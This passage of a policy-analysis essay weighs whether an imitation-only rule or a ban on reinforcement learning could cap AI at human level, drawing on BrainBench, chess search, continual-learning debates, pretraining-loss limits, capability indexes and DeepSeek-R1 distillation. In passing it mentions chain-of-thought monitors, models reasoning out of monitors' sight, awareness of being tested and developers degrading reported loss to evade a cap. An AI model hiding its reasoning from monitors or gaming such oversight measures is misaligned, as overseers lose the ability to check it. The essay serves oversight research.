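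None of these routes requires a new idea. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills, and *Transcendence* warns that removing errors isn't evidence of novel reasoning. But an answer assembled from several people's knowledge can be better than any expert's. A test called BrainBench provides the best evidence of this outside games and invented facts.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, paired each of 200 abstracts from recent papers with a version whose findings they had changed, then tested whether language models and neuroscientists could pick the original. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the one whose text it predicted better. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% correct, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only the answers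 from people who claimed the most expertise on each item raised the human score only to 66.2%.

BrainBench is directly relevant to an imitation-only rule because base models did better on it than the versions that developers had tuned for conversation. Much smaller models with narrower training also did well. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a follow-up, used versions of GPT-2 trained on neuroscience papers with the text reversed. A model with 124 million parameters matched the experts, and one with 774 million beat them. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) corrected mistakes in that experiment's set-up and again found that GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience equalled or exceeded the experts. Such models would satisfy a strict imitation-only rule.

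The models did much worse when Luo and colleagues showed them only the sentences that differed between the abstracts, so they were using the description of the study's background and methods rather than merely noticing clumsy wording in the altered versions. The success of the reversed models still suggests that the skill is closer to recognising patterns across thousands of papers than to reasoning forward from a method to its result. Choosing between two finished abstracts is also easier than writing down what an experiment will find.

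Models compare less well with experts on harder tests. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, with some answers given as numbers or free text. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts about 20%. The experts could tell which outcomes were predictable, with accuracy rising from about 5% on those they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they rated an outcome. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training went well beyond imitation, so the scores don't isolate the effect of imitation.

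People also do badly at predicting which of two AI research ideas will work better. According to *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a language-model system picked the better idea in 64.4% of 45 pairs, while a majority vote among five specialists was right in 48.9%, about chance. Counting only the best specialist on each topic raised the human score to 60%, or 27 right answers to the system's 29, so the system's lead over the best people is small.

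Some methods called imitation learning would not qualify under an imitation-only rule. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) says that an imitator isn't generally meant to outperform its expert. The program in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and Bossens, 2025) outperformed its demonstrators at Atari games and simulated robot control, but it also explored on its own and earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. An imitation-only rule would have to forbid this kind of exploration.

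### Speed, copies and tools

A model could also get far more done than a person even if its answers were no better. Suppose an imitator writes software exactly as well as a competent engineer, but ten times as fast. Running day and night, one copy does 87,600 hours of an engineer's work in a year, or about 44 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. A thousand copies do about 44,000 years of work. These numbers are invented, and many projects would have to wait for experiments, deliveries or decisions. Still, no rule about training methods limits how fast a finished model runs or how many copies a developer runs.

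The copies would be more useful for dividing up a large job than for voting on an answer, because they share the same misconceptions. They can catch one another's slips, but a thousand of their votes are far from a thousand independent judgments. Even different models tend to find the same items hard. On BrainBench, the correlation in item difficulty averaged 0.75 between two models, compared with 0.15 between a model and the human experts. A reviewer with different training, or a program that runs the code, would catch more of the errors that the copies share.

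Tools can also improve individual answers. Jacob and colleagues added a search procedure to Maia without further training. Starting from the current position, the program follows a few moves that the network predicts a person might play. A second output of the network estimates who would win from each resulting position. The program uses these estimates to decide which lines to examine next, and after 50 such steps it chooses a move based on how often it examined each one. With some settings, Maia with search beat plain Maia in more than 90% of games, a gap of roughly 380 rating points. It also predicted human moves better, which supports the idea that the original network could not look ahead.

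*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program that learned from 91 million human games. It searches longer in positions where it predicts that a person would stop to think. Versions of Allie played 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. Most versions tried to match the opponent's strength, and the one with this kind of search came within 49 rating points on average. It played about evenly with opponents rated 2500, which the researchers call grandmaster level. They kept the amount of search small because they wanted an even match, whereas the strongest chess programs examine tens of thousands of positions or more before each move.

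A user can also choose the skill level a model imitates. Allie takes a rating as part of its input, and the Maia Chess website now offers a single network that plays at any rating from 600 to 2600. If a model has learned from players of many levels, comparing it with its average teacher makes little sense, because anyone who wants the strongest play will choose the highest rating.

An imitation-only rule would allow all of this, since search doesn't change the model itself. Allie fits the rule less clearly, because it learned to estimate who is winning from the results of human games. It therefore learned from outcomes, though not from those of its own games.

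### Copying a skill without copying how people learn

Everything so far concerns abilities that people already had when they produced the data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that imitation can copy a person's skill at one moment but not the process by which people keep learning. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and adds that most current AI systems don't have it built in. A language model given an explanation in one conversation ordinarily retains none of it in the next.

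Byrnes illustrates the argument with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. After each round of games, training adjusts the program's weights (the numbers inside its network), and the improved network then plays better games to learn from. If this process stopped when AlphaZero reached a rating of 2500, it would be easy to train a second network to copy how AlphaZero played at that point. The second network could then be given a full record of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to 2500 and made to continue the record with its weights frozen. Byrnes asks whether its play would keep improving to 3500, as AlphaZero's would have with more games.

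Byrnes is confident that it wouldn't. AlphaZero's later discoveries depend on millions of earlier changes to its weights, each building on those before it. The frozen network would have to work out the effect of those changes in the limited number of steps it performs for each token. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this. In practice, Byrnes argues, the only way to find out what a large learning process will discover is to run it, and the discoveries then come from that process rather than from imitation.

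The same would go for people. A model might give a good imitation of Joe as he is today, or of Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, if the training data covers that branch. According to Byrnes, it couldn't reproduce that month of learning in a field that nobody has written about yet. Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that it would fail at difficult problems that the books don't directly answer, because each concept relies on others that are equally new to it. Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had tried this.

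The critics mainly reply that a model can write notes. Each new token passes through a fixed number of layers, but the model's output goes back in at the first layer, so a long chain of reasoning can contain many more steps than any single pass. A model that has half understood matrices could write itself an explanation and build on that. Byrnes answers that a model that couldn't make sense of the textbooks it read will have the same trouble with its own notes, whereas a person's understanding changes while she studies. One critic thought that a model might learn to write explanations particularly suited to itself, but agreed that current models were bad at this and doubted that pretraining alone would teach it.

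Other critics accept the limitation but blame the transformer, the design behind most language models, rather than imitation itself. A network with a large internal memory that changes as it reads might learn from examples of learning. A very small experiment provides a little evidence for this. One commenter trained a network with such a memory to imitate a simple rule for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The network was trained on runs of 50 choices but kept learning sensibly up to the hundredth.

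Larger experiments are harder to interpret. In one that a critic cited, a network trained on the record of a reinforcement learner's progress improved faster than the learner had. Byrnes pointed out that the record probably included the learner's later and better play, so the network could have improved faster by copying the finished strategy. The critic agreed that they had misread the graph. As a cleaner test, Byrnes suggested cutting the record off while the learner is still improving and checking whether the network ever does better than anything in it.

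The dispute also concerns how much new learning useful work requires. One critic argued that a model that has read nearly everything in computer science and statistics might automate AI research with few new concepts. Byrnes largely agrees about shorter tasks, and attributes models' success on programming jobs that take a person a day to the enormous amount of code they have already seen. A developer can train a new model every few months on whatever people have written in the meantime. Under an imitation-only rule, this would keep the model's knowledge up to date, but people would still have to make the discoveries first.

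If Byrnes is right, an imitation-only rule might keep AI well below human level at long projects that depend on new ideas, even though the same systems could outpredict neuroscientists and write routine software very quickly. Developers would then have a strong reason to add another way for the model to learn on the job, which could undo the cap, the safety of imitation, or both. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man program that first learns from people who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind when it trains itself to get the highest score.

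If the critics are right, an imitation-trained model could eventually learn as people do, and the rule would allow it. Running at a hundred times human speed, it could get through a century of study in a year. We have no record of what a person with that much experience can do, so it would be hard to say whether the model was still at human level.

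## How much would a ban on reinforcement learning take away?

Much of the evidence on this question comes from an argument about a different rule. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use pretraining loss to pace themselves. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the varied techniques of modern AI as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. On that view, a developer can learn a good deal about a finished system from its pretraining loss, which is measured before most of those techniques are applied.

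*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal's central paragraph, which calls for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour, and would then set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

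The loss scale does not show where human-level ability lies. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Yudkowsky responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Anyone who wanted to stop at human level would need another way to locate it on the scale.

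Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki's article, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But pretraining loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss doesn't account for anything the model gains afterwards.

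Kaplan backed this up with scores from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI built the ECI to combine many benchmarks into one score. The method assumes that a model's chance of passing a test depends on the model's ability and the test's difficulty. It estimates both from the pattern of results, so it can rank models that took different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 about 150. Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks to its version, most of them internal, and according to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes, the two versions' scores aren't directly comparable.

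The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI measured loss on its own code and Anthropic used other data, so OpenAI's losses of about 0.9 can't be compared with Anthropic's of about 0.279. The pattern within each company is still fairly clear. At OpenAI, the index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index.

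Recent models show smaller gaps of the same kind. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and an AECI of 175.8, while Claude Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and an AECI of 179.4.

Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses. The disagreement is over how much these advances matter, which anyone proposing to ban reinforcement learning also needs to know.

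### How much of the jump came from reinforcement learning?

A ban on reinforcement learning would probably take away less than the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that in the same months developers were also getting models to write out their reasoning and spending more computing power on each answer. The ban would forbid neither practice. A model trained to imitate people can learn to write out its reasoning from them, though perhaps not as well as it would with reinforcement learning.

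There is also an error in the other direction, because GPT-4o was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Cohen and colleagues described all the leading language models as products of reinforcement learning, and a strict ban would remove whatever it contributed to GPT-4o as well as what it added to o3. Nobody in this exchange published a score for a leading base model further trained only by imitation.

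Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, testing how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. On three of the measures, the best was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

Epoch AI dates the acceleration of the best ECI score to April 2024, after which it grew almost twice as fast. In a later comment on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist split the trend by company and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. If better chips or some other common cause had been responsible, both companies' models should have sped up at about the same time. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale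 reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later.

Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help its researchers. A sparse set of scores from two companies isn't enough evidence to settle whether they're right. The Sonnet figures also make it harder to date the speed-up, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 7.6 points over its predecessor at the same loss by February 2025.

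The gains were also uneven across subjects. The three Epoch AI measures that showed acceleration draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and training can reward correct ones. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and it had only about a year of earlier data, so a real change might have gone unnoticed. A ban would probably reduce performance most in mathematics and programming, and much less on a task such as BrainBench, where base models picked the real neuroscience result more often than their tuned versions did.

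### Nineteen open models

Vladimir Ivanov looked for a more general answer in open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a forum post of November 2026, took every reasoning model that had both an ECI score and an available base model, leaving out one that didn't fit on the machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, then fitted a straight-line formula:

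ECI score = a − b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

Among models whose base models predict equally well, the yearly gain, c, was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Covering the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would take a year and a half at 13.3 points a year and almost three years at 6.9.

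The formula fits well, accounting for 90% of the variation in scores. It made little difference whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or assorted text. Restricting the sample to one company's models changed the estimate more, but 52% was within the error bars of every variant Ivanov tried.

Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which is far from certain. The cap may slow progress by less than that, because the 19 developers were free to improve their base models, and a developer forbidden to do so would put more people and chips into everything else.

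The 52% includes more than the contribution of reinforcement learning, because c captures everything that raises a score without lowering the base model's loss, such as better demonstrations for fine-tuning, imitation of a stronger model's answers, and longer reasoning. The regression also leaves out the jump that came with the shift to reasoning models, since every model in the sample was already one. A ban would undo some of that jump too.

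The other 48% is also not what a ban would leave. The formula adds the two contributions, so a better base model adds the same number of points whatever the developer does next. In practice, a strong base model may add many more points with reinforcement learning than without it. To find out, someone would have to finish training base models of several strengths in two ways, once with reinforcement learning and once with imitation alone.

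### What better pretraining would still deliver

The loss of OpenAI's models changed very little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that time came after pretraining, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. A ban on reinforcement learning might have looked quite like a cap during that period, which has now ended.

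METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted a line with one bend to the losses of OpenAI's models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from o1's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take six and a half years at the old rate and eleven months at the new one. The multiple depends on how one draws the line, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten.

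OpenAI acknowledges that the test set behind the curve is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. But Ivanov found that the choice of text hardly mattered, which counts against this explanation, at least for open models.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the bend but thinks it has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then the fixes, the accumulated research and the unused computing power all took effect at once. If so, the fast rate reflects catching up and may not last. But a ban on reinforcement learning would still have allowed OpenAI to do all of this.

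Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. An internal model reached 0.225 in November. METR sees a speed-up at Anthropic too, though less clearly. According to 机器之心, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms. A ceiling on training computation would therefore be a poor backstop for a ban on reinforcement learning unless it were well below 10²⁶ operations.

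GPT-4.5 gives a hint of how much a lower loss raises ability by itself. Its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. Extending that line to GPT-6.2 Astra's loss predicts a score of about 178 without any new reinforcement learning, slightly more than the 176.4 that Astra achieved with it. That prediction can't be right if reinforcement learning gave o3 anything like 22 points. Ability evidently doesn't rise at a constant rate as loss falls, and two models are far too few to establish such a rate.

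The capability indexes show no bend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on December 5, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ in how well they predict and how well they use a long output, and better use of long outputs can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. The balance between the two may have shifted over time across OpenAI's models. If developers teach models to use long outputs well mainly through reinforcement learning, a ban would hold back that skill while letting the base models improve.

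However, better base models have less need for long outputs. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning. A developer under a ban would still get at least this improvement from pretraining.

### A loss limit, a ban, or both

The two rules have nearly opposite gaps.

| Rule | What developers could still improve |
|---|---|
| Loss limit only | Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on demonstrations, longer reasoning, search and tools |
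| Ban on reinforcement learning only | Base models without limit, fine-tuning on demonstrations, longer reasoning, search and tools |
| Both | Fine-tuning on demonstrations, longer reasoning, search and tools |

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, an article for the AI Futures Project, think a limit on pretraining loss could fail because it leaves later training unrestricted. They find it plausible that further training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build still smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the limit as a first step, to which other limits could be added. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, asked whether OpenAI really meant to allow all training after pretraining, and Davidmanheim agreed that a limit on pretraining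 alone is "fundamentally insufficient".

Each rule also changes what developers work on. Kaplan worries that under a loss limit, companies would build on smaller base models and push reinforcement learning harder, which may be the more dangerous way to gain ability. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules on which a model practises. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

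Kaplan also compared four models that went through the later stages of training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit improved with the strength of the base model, from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this preliminary, and the result is complicated by the fact that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested.

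A ban on reinforcement learning would shift effort into pretraining. If Kaplan is right about the dangers, that shift is a point in the ban's favour, but it would not help the ban cap AI at human level. It would also cause a problem OpenAI fears with stronger base models, that they do more of their thinking where no monitor can read it.

Using both rules closes the largest gap in each, but it leaves a problem that Larsen and colleagues call overhang. Researchers could keep inventing better training methods without using them in a large run. If a rival stole the methods, a company broke the agreement, or the limit expired, AI ability could quickly rise to near where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a rule that also restrains research into pretraining algorithms. They think a limit could still be worthwhile despite overhang, because the benefit of the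 delay may outweigh the harm of faster progress later, and because some limits might never lift or might lift gradually.

They note that Pachocki's version builds up somewhat less unused progress than a cap on general ability, because it lets the later stages of training advance. A ban on reinforcement learning would also build up unused progress, because base models would keep improving and reinforcement learning could later be applied to them. The 15.5-point lead of o1 over GPT-4o gives some idea of the gain from that step.

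Somebody would also have to judge compliance. Pachocki's article doesn't say who, and Larsen and colleagues' support depends partly on a reasonable third party doing it. They expect such a body could easily put together a shared test set for all the leading companies. The body would have to correct for differences in how models split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200, but one splits the page into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an uncorrected limit would affect Anthropic first.

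A harder problem is that a developer could make its reported loss worse without weakening the finished model, so the adjudicator would need technically competent auditors.

A ban on reinforcement learning has no equivalent number to compare across companies. Whoever judges compliance would have to establish how a developer trained its model, rather than measure the model itself.

### New abilities or latent ones?

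With both rules in force, how capable a system a developer could build depends on which abilities the permitted base models already have. Researchers disagree about this. On one view, pretraining has already supplied the abilities, and reinforcement learning makes a model use them reliably. Pachocki's use of the word "harnessing" suggests this view. On the other view, reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that it didn't have before. Kaplan writes that it "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code, though a single verb is weak evidence that he holds this view.

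A natural test is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base model can solve 90 of them, each with a 2% chance per attempt, and never solves the other ten. After reinforcement learning, the model solves 70 of the 90 with an 80% chance per attempt and can no longer solve the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about two problems and the trained model solves 56. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly 90 and the trained model solves 70. This would mean training had made the model more reliable and slightly narrower. If the trained model also solved some of the ten that the base model never solves, that would be evidence that training had added a new ability.

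The test can count lucky guesses as successes. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in a thousand attempts. Checking the model's working helps to exclude such cases.

There is also a mathematical argument for the latent view. When the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model takes its standard form, the best possible result of training is

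p_new(answer) ∝ p_old(answer) × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0 and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of passing by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that passed once in a thousand attempts now passes about 96% of the time. The passing answers keep their old proportions to one another, and an answer that had no chance at all before still has none. In this idealised case, reinforcement learning only reweights what the model could already produce.

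But language models give almost every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so nearly everything is latent in that sense, including proofs that nobody will ever find. If a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. Rewarding success on this problem alone would achieve nothing, because there would be almost no successes to reinforce.

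However, the model solves a ten-step problem about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to work. If practice on these problems raises the reliability of each step from 50% to 95%, and the improvement carries over to the 30-step problem, the model will solve that problem about 21% of the time. One could call this a new ability, since no practical number of attempts by the base model would have revealed it, or a more reliable use of steps that the base model already got right half the time.

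For a cap, the cost of getting the same answer legally matters more than which description is right. Developers could still legally draw many samples from the base model and select among them. Suppose each attempt costs ten cents. An answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts would then cost about $100, and one that turns up once in a billion would cost about $100 million. Under a ban, the first answer would still be easy to get, but almost no one could afford the second.

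This price would fall as base models improve, because the ban doesn't restrict pretraining. If a better base model gets each of the 30 steps right 70% of the time instead of 50%, it solves the problem about once in 44,000 attempts, and the $100 million answer costs about $4,400. Small improvements at each step multiply over a long problem, so the recent fall in loss matters a lot to a ban on reinforcement learning, and adding a loss limit would make the ban considerably stronger.

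Outcome-based reinforcement learning needs some way to score attempts, and the same scorer can usually score a base model's samples. So repeated sampling works best as a substitute for reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning seems to have helped most. A company that answers millions of ordinary questions a day could not afford a thousand attempts at each, so a ban would make its product much worse. But a laboratory that wanted one important proof could afford a great many attempts. A ban would therefore hinder everyday work, much of which people can do anyway, more than the rare, valuable results that a human-level cap is supposed to prevent.

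A ban would, however, limit a model to what people have worked out when a problem needs steps that the base model would almost never take. If a solution needs three such steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance, sampling has no realistic chance of finding it, even with a moderately better base model. The steps could be found only through training that built up to them, or by a person who took them first and wrote them down. The index scores don't show how much of the progress since o1 is of this kind, because we would expect to see a rise of 6.9 points a year at fixed loss whether reinforcement learning were teaching new steps or making old ones more reliable.

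## Where does imitation end and reinforcement learning begin?

A ban on reinforcement learning needs a test that separates it from imitation. The training formula does not provide one, because the same formula covers both.

Let π(y) be the probability that a model makes attempt y at some task, and R(y) the score that the attempt receives. The expected reward is J = Σ π(y) R(y). Training adjusts the model's weights in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient, written ∇J. The scores don't depend on the weights, so

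∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

The term ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes attempt y more likely. Imitation training follows the same direction when someone puts y in the dataset as an example to copy. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the failures drop out of the sum:

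∇J = (success rate) × E[∇log π(y), averaged over successful attempts]

In the shop's case, four of the sixteen repairs pass the tests. Reinforcement learning moves the weights in the same direction as imitating those four repairs would, but only a quarter as far, and the developer can make up the difference by using steps four times as large. Developers commonly subtract the average score from each repair's score, which makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their direction on average.

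Imitation can also be written as reinforcement learning. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) and *GFT* (2026) both do this for ordinary fine-tuning on an expert's example. The model gets a reward of 1 for reproducing the example exactly and 0 for anything else. A weight of 1/π(y), where π(y) is the model's probability of producing the example, compensates for how rarely it would do so. A rule against every method that can be written as reinforcement learning would therefore also ban training models to imitate people.

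### Imitating one's own successes

A developer can use this equivalence to do reinforcement learning with only imitation software. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing a certain kind of bug on each try. With 64 tries per bug, it fixes about 960 of 1,000 such bugs, compared with about 50 with one try each. The developer discards the failed attempts and fine-tunes the model on the working repairs, using the same loss as for examples written by people.

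The developer then repeats the process. If training on the easier bugs raises the model's success rate on a harder bug from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one successful repair in 64 tries rises from less than 1% to 47%, and the harder bug can be included in the next dataset.

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that fine-tuning on valid attempts alone is a special case of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They also tried it on a small open model, Qwen3 4B, with 1,000 tasks in each of three kinds of planning puzzle. A program checked the model's plans, and they fine-tuned the model on the valid ones, choosing the shortest when a task had several.

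After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many tasks as before in two of the puzzles, and five times as many in the third. In a puzzle about restacking blocks, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35. It had no human demonstrations or stronger model to copy. Training and testing used the same tasks, so part of the gain may come from repeating solutions the model had already found, but it had to find the longer plans itself before it could repeat them.

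Human examples can go through the same filter. A developer might collect a million code repairs by programmers and keep those that pass the tests. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that fine-tuning on such data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective when rewards are sparse. The bound follows from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the model's probability for an example divided by its probability under the process that produced the data. The two sides are equal only when u is 1. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, point out that the bound therefore loosens as the model moves away from the source of its data.

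One round of filtered imitation can improve a model only by a limited amount. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training without negative examples rewards a model for staying close to its source, which limits its progress until the developer samples again. A developer using recorded human repairs can't sample again unless people write more, but one using the model's own repairs can, and each round then starts from a better source than the last.

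Filtered imitation resembles reinforcement learning but often does worse, particularly at reasoning, as *Agent Q* (2024) reported. Developers now commonly use both. *CUA-Master* (2026) uses several rounds of fine-tuning on verified recordings to train agents to operate computers, then uses outcome-based reinforcement learning to get past a plateau. Banning only the last stage would probably make such agents somewhat less capable. The gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may be narrow, though, since Qin and Springenberg found that slightly changing how fine-tuning weights its examples made it competitive with more advanced reinforcement-learning algorithms.

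The way the field defines its terms would make a ban on reinforcement learning easy to get around. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot training, classifies methods by their learning objective. Under its definition, fitting a model to recorded actions is supervised learning even when the model itself produced those actions. A developer could have a model attempt a task, fine-tune it on selected attempts, repeat this ten times, and still accurately report that, under that definition, it had used only supervised learning.

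### Imitating a model that learned from outcomes

A developer can also train a model to imitate another model that learned by trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-documented case.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model without fine-tuning it on human examples. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers, and a set of rules scored them for a correct result and the required format, but not for their reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The base model had not been taught to answer questions, so the rise overstates what outcome rewards would add to a model already well trained by imitation.

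DeepSeek skipped the human examples on the grounds that training a model to replicate human thinking limits its performance to what the examples contain and keeps it from finding better ways to reason that aren't human-like. People who want an imitation-only cap are hoping for this limit.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built a more polished model, R1, in several stages. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, one of these stages, between two stages of reinforcement learning, was filtered imitation. The model generated candidate answers, and DeepSeek kept the best and then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples.

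DeepSeek then fine-tuned several smaller open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation. The smaller models, called students, had no reinforcement learning of their own. For comparison, DeepSeek also trained the base model of one student, Qwen2.5-32B, directly on outcomes for more than 10,000 steps.

| Training given to Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
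|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Imitation of R1's outputs | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The imitator did better on all four tests. Even a student with 1.5 billion parameters got 28.9% on the AIME, while GPT-4o got 9.3%.

Later comparisons are mixed. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the same 32-billion-parameter base model averaged 93.6% on a set of reasoning tests after training with a newer reinforcement-learning recipe, against 91.4% for DeepSeek's student. But *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that training on fewer than 1,000 of R1's solutions to old AIME problems could improve this base model more than direct reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems. The researchers left in R1's wrong answers, about 15% of the total.

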